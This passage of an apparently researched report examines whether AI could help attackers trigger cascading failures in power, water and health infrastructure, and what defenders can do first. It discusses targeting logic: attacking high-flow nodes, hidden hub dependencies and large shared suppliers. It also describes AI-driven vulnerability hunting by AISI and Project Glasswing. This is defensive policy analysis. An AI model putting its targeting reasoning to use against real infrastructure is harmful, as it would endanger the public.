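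Euronews (2025) reports that Spain lost 15 gigawatts, about 60 percent of its supply, in five seconds, and that the outage disrupted transport, mobile networks and internet connections. The Government of Spain (2025) found no evidence that a cyberattack had caused it. The government attributed the outage to a combination of too little voltage control, earlier measures that had raised the voltage while countering oscillations, and generators that disconnected, some of them improperly.

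The blackout also did not spread beyond the cross-border lines that disconnected. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* reports no significant disturbance in the rest of the European system. The same connections then helped with the recovery. Spain's grid operator re-energised its first substation through France about ten minutes after the collapse and had restored 99.95 percent of demand by seven the next morning (Red Eléctrica, 2025). This fits the research on load sharing better than it fits the simple model, since the links between grids were useful partly because they could disconnect.

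Neither blackout grew through power and communication networks repeatedly knocking each other out. In 2003, the alarm software failed because of a programming error, not a loss of power, and the Iberian blackout took down phone networks rather than the reverse. The Texas failures of February 2021 came closer to a feedback loop, because power cuts also stopped some of the equipment that supplied gas to power stations. So the feedback that Buldyrev and colleagues describe can happen, but large blackouts can also happen without it.

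The failures at Change Healthcare and CrowdStrike each disrupted many organisations that relied on the same supplier. Thousands of medical providers depended on Change Healthcare to deal with the insurers who pay them. In a survey by the American Hospital Association, 74 percent of hospitals reported direct effects on patient care, such as delayed approval for treatment. The failure did not have to spread from one hospital to another. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, too late to prevent widespread disruption. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected less than 1 percent of Windows computers, but the disruption was much greater than that share suggests because those computers were concentrated in large organisations, including airlines and hospitals.

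The CrowdStrike update also set off a cascade inside Delta Air Lines. The airline's crew-scheduling system could not keep up with the changes, so Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and took far longer to recover than most of its rivals. At Colonial Pipeline, much of the spread came through human decisions. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and drivers who feared a shortage then helped cause one by filling their tanks.

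Of the three attacks, the one on Change Healthcare came closest to a national emergency on the severity scale used here, because it affected an essential service across a whole country for weeks and the government had to help with advance payments. Health care was seriously disrupted, but hospitals stayed open. The attackers did not need to understand hospital equipment or even know which hospitals depended on the company.

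### Why the Polish grid stayed up

The attack in Poland tested an assumption on which Korkali and colleagues differ from Buldyrev and colleagues, namely whether generators stop when they lose their control link. Attackers cut communication between at least 30 wind and solar farms and the companies that manage the local grid. CyberScoop's *After major Poland energy grid cyberattack, CISA issues warning to U.S. audience* quotes CISA's account that the farms kept producing power, although the operator could not monitor or control them as designed.

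The attackers had enough access that they might also have stopped generation. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, losing the combined output of all 30 sites still would not have affected the stability of the Polish power system at the time. Spare capacity elsewhere would have covered the loss.

Polish politicians gave conflicting accounts of how much worse the attacks could have been. The prime minister, Donald Tusk, said they would not have caused a total blackout but could have left 500,000 people without electricity, according to Insurance Journal's *Polish Premier Blames Russia for Cyberattack on Energy Facilties* (2026). The deputy prime minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said the country had come "very close" to a blackout, according to *Poland came "very close" to blackout in December due to Russian cyberattack* (Krychkovska and Oliynyk, 2026). The technical finding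 supports Tusk's account for the wind and solar farms, but it does not cover the large heat and power plant, where security software blocked the destructive program. Losing that plant would mainly have affected the heat it supplies to almost half a million customers.

The attack on thirty small wind, solar and heat plants was too small to unbalance Poland's grid, but an attack on several hundred might unbalance it. Dragos notes that such plants are more numerous than the central facilities hit in earlier attacks on Ukraine, rely heavily on remote connections and often receive less investment in security. An attacker could reach several hundred more easily if they shared a weakness. At the smaller heat and power plant, the intruder came in through a private mobile network whose settings let any connected device communicate with any other. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025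 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes this arrangement as common among the Polish organisations it surveyed.

### Random and targeted failures

An attacker who knows where to strike should do more damage than a storm that strikes anywhere. Hines and colleagues measured the difference in their simulated grid areas, each of which had between 336 and 1,473 nodes. They removed ten nodes from each area, chosen in different ways:

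| How the ten nodes were chosen | Average share of demand cut off |
|---|---|
| Those carrying the least power | 5% |
| At random | 20% |
| Those carrying the most power | 72% |

An informed choice of nodes to attack did 3.6 times as much damage as a random choice, and a badly mistaken one did a quarter as much. When Hines and colleagues measured damage by the length of the routes between nodes, the worst attack was on nodes that many shortest routes pass through. When they measured it by how many generators each node could still reach, it was on the nodes with the most links. Only their simulation of power flows showed that attacking the nodes carrying the most power did the most damage. An AI working only from a diagram of connections could confidently pick the wrong targets.

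Some networks have a few hubs with many links and a large number of minor nodes. On its own, such a network withstands random failures well, because they mostly hit minor nodes. Buldyrev and colleagues found that the same structure makes networks more vulnerable to random failures when two of them depend on each other, since a hub in one may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. Accidents can then bring down hubs, so the difference in damage between random failures and skilled attacks shrinks. But an attacker who knew which minor node a hub depended on could disable the hub by attacking a node that nobody thought worth guarding. In theory, then, knowing the hidden dependencies in this scenario would help an attacker more than any other information.

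### The map an attacker would need

Nobody has a complete and current map of these dependencies, and even the researchers who come closest have to simplify. Hines and colleagues used planning data that a US federal regulator releases only on request. In a few areas, the recorded flows already exceeded the lines' rated limits, so they had to raise the limits before the simulation would run properly. Korkali and colleagues say that no single model captures all the ways a blackout spreads. Engineers can predict the effect of one failed line well, but their methods for predicting long sequences of failures are still immature.

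The investigation of the Iberian blackout suggests how hard it would be to predict whether a failure would spread. ENTSO-E's panel of 49 experts had access to operators' records and still took ten months to explain the blackout. In the Spanish government's inquiry, some data was contradictory or incomplete, and some never arrived. An attacker trying to predict the same chain of events would have had less information and no outcome to check the prediction against.

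The dependencies also change from day to day. On the evening before the blackout, one of ten power stations scheduled to help control voltage reported that it would be unavailable, and the grid operator did not schedule a replacement for the middle of the next day. A plan based on that afternoon's schedule would have been out of date by that night. Routine repairs to a town's pumps have the same effect on a smaller scale.

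When an attack depends on hitting several targets at once, the chances of getting each one right multiply, as they do for the scenario's five conditions. An attacker who identified each critical component correctly 70 percent of the time, with independent errors, would identify all ten of ten components only about 3 percent of the time. An attack may still do damage if some targets are wrong, but a planned regional cascade is much harder to cause than a single well-chosen disruption.

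An AI with continuing access to many operators' records could update its map of dependencies as equipment went in and out of service and simulate thousands of combinations overnight, but the gaps in the records would remain. The dependencies that AI itself adds are especially hard to map. Thapa and colleagues observe that the tools for listing the models, data sources and services behind an AI system are immature, so operators cannot fully list those behind their own. They say evidence on cascades between sectors is thin partly because such cascades are hard to observe and validate. Researchers' test systems usually have fixed boundaries, while real failures cross from one company or sector to another.

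Repair also hinders an attacker. *Recovery of Interdependent Networks* (Di Muro, La Rocca and colleagues, 2016) reports simulations in which a cascade stops and the system recovers fully if failed nodes are likely enough to be repaired during the collapse. Repair is little help in a blackout that takes half a minute, but it matters when a failure spreads over days through missing parts and empty tanks.

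None of these limits protects much against an attack on a shared supplier. Suppose a region has 100 maintenance firms, one serving 60 utilities and the others two each. An attacker who picked a firm at random would reach between two and three utilities on average. An attacker who picked the largest would reach 60, about 23 times as many. The firm's advertising would probably be enough to identify it. Records showing which of the 60 utilities had no spare pump would make the attack worse, but NotPetya and the attack on Viasat caused wide disruption without such records.

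## Can defenders find and fix the same weaknesses first?

AI now lets defenders find software flaws faster than people can fix them, so it helps most where repairs are quick, but repairs to industrial equipment are often slow. The fragile dependencies in this scenario also lie between firms, where usually nobody has the job of looking for them.

### Why defenders might gain more from AI

The owner of a system already holds the drawings, fault histories and contracts that an attacker would have to steal. The owner can also test the system openly and repair the weaknesses found, which stops any later attacker from using them. The Frontier Model Forum describes AI systems used this way as "friendly attackers" and says they can also draft and test fixes, sort security alerts and rewrite old software in safer programming languages. The forum's members sell such systems, but the forum also warns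 that small water, energy and health care operators are especially exposed, because automation makes them worth attacking.

Whether these advantages are enough depends on how long repairs take. Suppose attackers and defenders each need 300 days to find a flaw, and defenders need another 180 to fix it everywhere. Attackers then have 180 days to use it. If AI cuts the search to ten days for both sides, attackers still have 180 days. To shorten that period, defenders have to repair faster or start searching earlier.

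AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. That is roughly the head start defenders have, provided that AI companies keep attackers off their closed models. Four months is enough time to update a website, but a plant that installs updates only during a yearly shutdown would take six months on average to fix a flaw discovered on a random day, and could take up to a year.

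Defenders also have to use the tools, and fewer than 8 percent of industrial companies have a robust AI deployment, according to Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), a press release about research that two security vendors sponsored. Some caution is reasonable. Official guidance from CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, warns that an AI model of an industrial process can become less accurate over time, and that AI can lead staff to bypass safety procedures.

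### Two weeks on AISI's own cloud platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff used several leading models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of AISI's own research platform. The exercise assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted other researchers' data.

The staff tried three methods. In the first, a model read the platform's source code and reported problems. This took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many turned out to be minor, impossible to exploit or deliberate design choices. Only the most experienced engineers could sort the reports, so this method took the most human time.

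In the other two methods, a model probed the running system, either alone or with a researcher approving each action. Both methods found a five-step route from an ordinary account to other users' data. One model found it for less than £150, and the whole exercise used less than £1,000 of AI time. AISI fixed the flaw, which its engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed.

The trial supports the idea that AI can find combinations of weaknesses that people overlook, at least within one organisation. It also shows how much AISI benefited from having a safe copy to attack, engineers who knew the code and the authority to change it. A small water utility may have none of these, and a copy of a pumping station costs far more than a copy of a cloud platform. The detection results were less encouraging. A basic commercial alarm system flagged nothing, although a more advanced one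 detected some of the aggressive behaviour.

### What Project Glasswing found and what got fixed

Anthropic began a much larger effort in April 2026, when it gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software. By late May, they had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use. Most of those flaws were still a long way from being fixed:

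| Stage for serious flaws in open-source projects, May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws | 1,587 |
| Real and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 reports include some that Anthropic sent without checking, because maintainers asked for them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies fixing their own code moved faster, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available Anthropic model. This supports the claim that owners have an advantage, but also suggests the advantage shrinks when the person who finds a flaw has to ask someone else to fix it.

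Outsiders doubted some of the figures. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected to the lack of published detail and the small number of patched flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger when the project was almost five months old. Of 26,153 findings, 2,736 had reached the ledger, which marked 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as patched, and Garrity could not explain the difference. Among the findings that both Claude and maintainers had scored, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way.

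Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, but he accepts that AI is very useful for finding them. The withdrawals may also look worse than they are, because withdrawing a mistaken report usually takes less time than fixing a real flaw. Even by Anthropic's higher count, fewer than 2 percent of the findings had led to a patch.

It is unclear how much of this work has reached industrial equipment. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced about 150 more participants in over 15 countries, including power, water and health care organisations. But neither Anthropic's May figures nor Garrity's analysis separates industrial products from other software. One of the flaws was in an encryption library that billions of devices use. For a fix to that library to protect a pump, the library's maintainers have to write it, the controller's manufacturer has to include it in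 an update, and the utility or its contractor has to install the update. In its figures, Anthropic counts a patch as finished after the first step.

### Why industrial repairs are slow

A water plant may have to stop treating water to install an update, so operators test updates first and wait for a planned shutdown. Some old equipment gets no updates because its manufacturer no longer supports it. In *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026), John Strand, who owns a security testing company, says that some of these systems cannot even be isolated without serious operational problems.

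Surveys by the SANS Institute report how long recovery takes after an incident, not how long it takes to install a patch. SANS (2025) found that nearly 20 percent of incidents took more than a month to fix. The 2026 survey covered 696 industrial security professionals. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 31 percent of ransomware incidents stopped a system or site for eight to 30 days, and 11 percent for one to three months. The longest shutdown lasted a year, according to *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026).

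Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, found that attackers took an average of five days to exploit flaws disclosed in 2023, down from 32 days in the previous two years. That average covers all kinds of software, and it may be shorter now because the figure predates the strongest AI models. If attackers need only five days, a plant that updates once a year will almost always patch too late, so it has to rely on protections that work while the flaw is still there.

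Defenders may also be getting slower to notice attacks. According to Hinton, the 2026 respondents detected 41 percent of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in each of the previous two years. SANS's 2025 report put that year's share at "nearly half", so the drop may be smaller than Hinton describes.

### Weaknesses that no single firm can see

If two towns rely on the same spare motor, a faster search of one utility's records would not reveal the overlap. The contractor could find it in its own files, and the fix would be to buy another motor rather than patch software.

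However, the contractor has little reason to look. It doesn't pay for the town's lost water, its customers may not have agreed to let it compare their files, and a second motor costs money. An attacker who steals the files faces none of these obstacles. In this part of the scenario, the defenders' advantage therefore depends on whether someone with access to several firms' records also has a duty or a contract to check them.

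### Measures that break the chain

Because all five conditions have to hold, defenders can stop an attack by breaking any one of them. The following measures would help even against a weakness that nobody had discovered:

| Measure | Condition it breaks | How it would help the contractor's customers | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on who can read maintenance data | Finding the dependency | A stolen login opens one town's files, not sixty | An intruder who takes an administrator's account |
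| Supplier access that is off by default and logged | Getting in | The contractor can connect only when a town switches the link on | An intruder who waits for a real repair |
| Separation of office and industrial networks | Causing a physical or service effect | Someone who has entered the billing system cannot command a pump | A forgotten modem or shared password |
| Practised manual operation | Causing a physical or service effect | Staff keep water flowing without the controller | Too few trained staff, or a broken pump |
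| Diversity of suppliers | Spreading the failure | One bad update reaches twenty towns, not sixty | Two suppliers that use the same component |
| Software inventories | Defenders acting too late | Each town knows within hours whether it has the faulty component | An outdated or incomplete list |
| Spare parts | Defenders acting too late | A town replaces a ruined motor in a day | More failures than spares |

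Switching off supplier access between repairs costs little and makes simultaneous attacks much harder. If the contractor needs two hours a month at each utility, each connection is open about 0.3 percent of the time. On average, fewer than one of the sixty connections would be open at a random moment, so an intruder inside the contractor's systems could not reach them all on the same morning. The intruder could still plant malicious code during each repair and trigger it later, so operators also need logs and somebody to read them. For continuous monitoring, a one-way device can send readings out without letting commands in, although the readings may help an attacker who has another way to reach the pump.

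Some evidence suggests that separating networks works. Summarising investigations by Dragos, SANS writes that the same intrusions were "slower, louder, and easier to manage" where operators had designed their networks to contain them. SANS gives no figures for the difference, and it sells training in this kind of defence.

Using several contractors makes the largest failure less likely but small ones more common. Suppose a contractor has a 1 percent chance each year of a break-in that stops all its customers. With one contractor, all sixty utilities have a 1 percent chance of failing together. With three independent contractors serving twenty each, the chance of some failure rises to about 3 percent, but the chance of losing all sixty in the same year falls to one in a million. But changing suppliers is slow. In the 2026 SANS survey, 42 percent of respondents said that replacing their main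 automation vendor would take one to three years, and 28 percent said three to five.

Spare parts involve a similar trade-off. If each of sixty pumps has an independent 2 percent chance of failing in a given month, and the contractor restocks monthly, five shared spares are enough in more than 99.8 percent of months. But if one attack ruins twenty motors, fifteen towns will have to wait for replacements. Companies usually plan their stocks around ordinary breakdowns, so somebody would have to pay for extra spares that may sit unused for decades.

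### How many plants can run by hand

Manual operation is valuable because it doesn't depend on finding the flaw or the intruder, but few organisations are confident they could sustain it. In the 2026 SANS survey, 15 percent of respondents said they were fully capable of continuing safe production in critical processes by hand for more than 48 hours without central computer control, 34 percent said they were partially capable, and 40 percent did not know (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*).

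This doesn't mean that 85 percent of plants would stop, because "partially capable" could cover a plant that supplies most of its customers, and some respondents who did not know may work at plants that could manage well. The respondents were security staff, who may know less about manual running than the operators on shift. SANS also did not draw a random sample of plants, and seven security vendors sponsored the survey. An earlier SANS survey, reported in 2023, was more hopeful and found that 56 percent of organisations had a documented and practised plan for reduced or manual running. But that survey asked a different question, and a plan may cover only a few hours.

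Senior managers were much more optimistic. In a separate, smaller SANS survey, every security leader who answered expected production to continue after attackers took over the company's office network, and 62 percent expected it to run temporarily under manual control. The question assumed that the industrial systems were intact, which made it easier to say yes. Yet only 58 percent of the leaders' practice exercises required plant managers and frontline operators to attend, so many of the people who would run the plant had not rehearsed with the leaders.

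Testing seems to help, though the evidence is only a correlation. Among organisations that test their recovery plans every year and include industrial systems in them, 46 percent expected to restore their most important site within a day, compared with 27 percent of all respondents. These figures are predictions, and well-funded organisations may both test more and recover faster. Hinton cites research by the data-recovery company Cohesity that found real recoveries took about twice as long as planned.

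Forty-eight hours is also a modest standard for this scenario. Meeting it would get a town through most local disruptions, but a national emergency lasts for days to weeks. Staff can work double shifts for two days but not for a month. In addition, 68 percent of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at serious risk.

### Who is responsible for a risk that crosses firms

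Most laws make each operator responsible for its own suppliers. They differ in whether they also place duties on the suppliers themselves:

| Rules | Who has the duty | What the rules require | Gap in this scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium-sized and large operators, and firms that manage other organisations' systems | Manage security risks, including those from direct suppliers | Many small utilities, and suppliers' own suppliers |
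| EU: Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | Build products securely, provide updates and list software components | Most equipment already in use |
| US sector rules | Mostly the operator | Varies widely between electricity, pipelines and water | No general duty on suppliers |
| UK: 2018 regulations and the bill of November 2025 | Operators; the bill adds managed service providers and designated critical suppliers | Manage security risks and report incidents | A supplier whose importance no regulator has noticed |

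NIS2 comes closest to covering the contractor directly, because a firm that remotely maintains other organisations' systems may count as a managed service provider. The directive also lets EU bodies and member states jointly assess the risks of particular supply chains. A companion law on the resilience of critical entities requires governments to consider how sectors depend on one another. These assessments could identify a major shared supplier, but they are probably too broad to identify something as small as one spare motor.

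From September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. Most of its other duties apply from December 2027. Products sold before December 2027 are largely exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, so the Act will do little for a controller installed in 2010 that stays in service until 2035. Manufacturers must prepare a list of software components but do not have to publish it, so a utility may still have to ask for it.

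American rules vary most. Large power companies must plan for supplier risk and be able to see and cut off vendors' remote sessions. Water utilities that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their own risks. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cybersecurity to state inspections, but withdrew the measure in 2023 after states and water associations challenged it in court. In *OT cyber policy*, Messieh (2024) criticises American policy for reacting to particular events without treating industrial security as a connected system.

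The British bill, as introduced in November 2025, would let regulators designate a supplier as critical and regulate it directly. This fits the scenario well if the regulator knows which suppliers matter. Sixty utilities could each assess the pump contractor and find it acceptable, but none of them would have considered what happens if all sixty need it at once.

Regulation may reduce harm even where it doesn't prevent attacks. SANS (2025) found that regulated sites had about as many incidents as other sites but almost 50 percent fewer financial and safety effects. Regulated sites may also be larger and richer, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

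### The industry coalition's proposals

On 17 November 2026, the OT Cyber Coalition, a US industry group, published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. The paper draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and argues that keeping services running should be a central aim of AI security policy. It recommends stronger requirements on manufacturers, protection for equipment that nobody can patch, more money for poorly funded operators and support for AI-based defences. It also cites the SANS figure of 15 percent.

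The coalition's members would benefit from much of this spending. Five industrial security vendors founded it as a lobbying group in 2022, according to *US cyber firms seek tech standards as Russian hacking fears grow* (The Star, 2022). One of them, Claroty, also sponsored the 2026 SANS survey. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that the coalition had urged CISA in October to set binding rules for industrial systems in federal buildings. Agencies would probably have to buy products to comply.

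This interest is a reason to examine the measures the group favours, but not to dismiss its diagnosis. A software vendor earns nothing from spare motors and manual drills, so the group's call for resilience is more credible than its call for AI-based defences. Strand has a different objection, saying that the advice is good but 15 to 20 years late, and that reports like this one give operators of old equipment no realistic way to follow it.

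### A map that helps both sides

The obvious way to find dependencies between firms is to combine their records, but the resulting map would also be very useful to an attacker who stole it. Muncaster reports that SANS advises each organisation to map its dependence on vendors and key staff. A regional map would also show which towns share a contractor, a spare part or a power line.

Attackers can gather this information even if defenders never make such a map. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that state-backed groups are already mapping the control loops of industrial sites, and the contractor's files are already a partial map. Without a map of their own, defenders may be the only side that has not looked for these dependencies. But if they make one, a thief who now has to break into many firms and reconcile their records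 would need only one successful theft to get a list that experts had already checked.

Much depends on whether defenders fix what they find. Suppose a map reveals twenty brittle dependencies and the region fixes fifteen within a year. Someone who then steals the map gets five useful entries. If the region has no money for repairs, the thief gets all twenty, and the map has mainly saved them work. Project Glasswing carries a similar risk because Anthropic holds records of thousands of suspected flaws that nobody has patched yet. A region should set aside money for repairs before it starts mapping.

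Defenders can also learn about shared weaknesses without building a full map. The contractor could search its own records for any spare part that more than one town counts on, and tell only those towns. To find links between contractors, a regulator could ask a few narrow questions, such as who supplies each town's emergency pumps, warn the towns whose answers overlap, and then delete the answers. This would miss dependencies that nobody thought to ask about, which a broad AI search might find. A region could run such a search on a computer with no outside connection, keep only the short list of findings, and give each operator only the findings that concern it.
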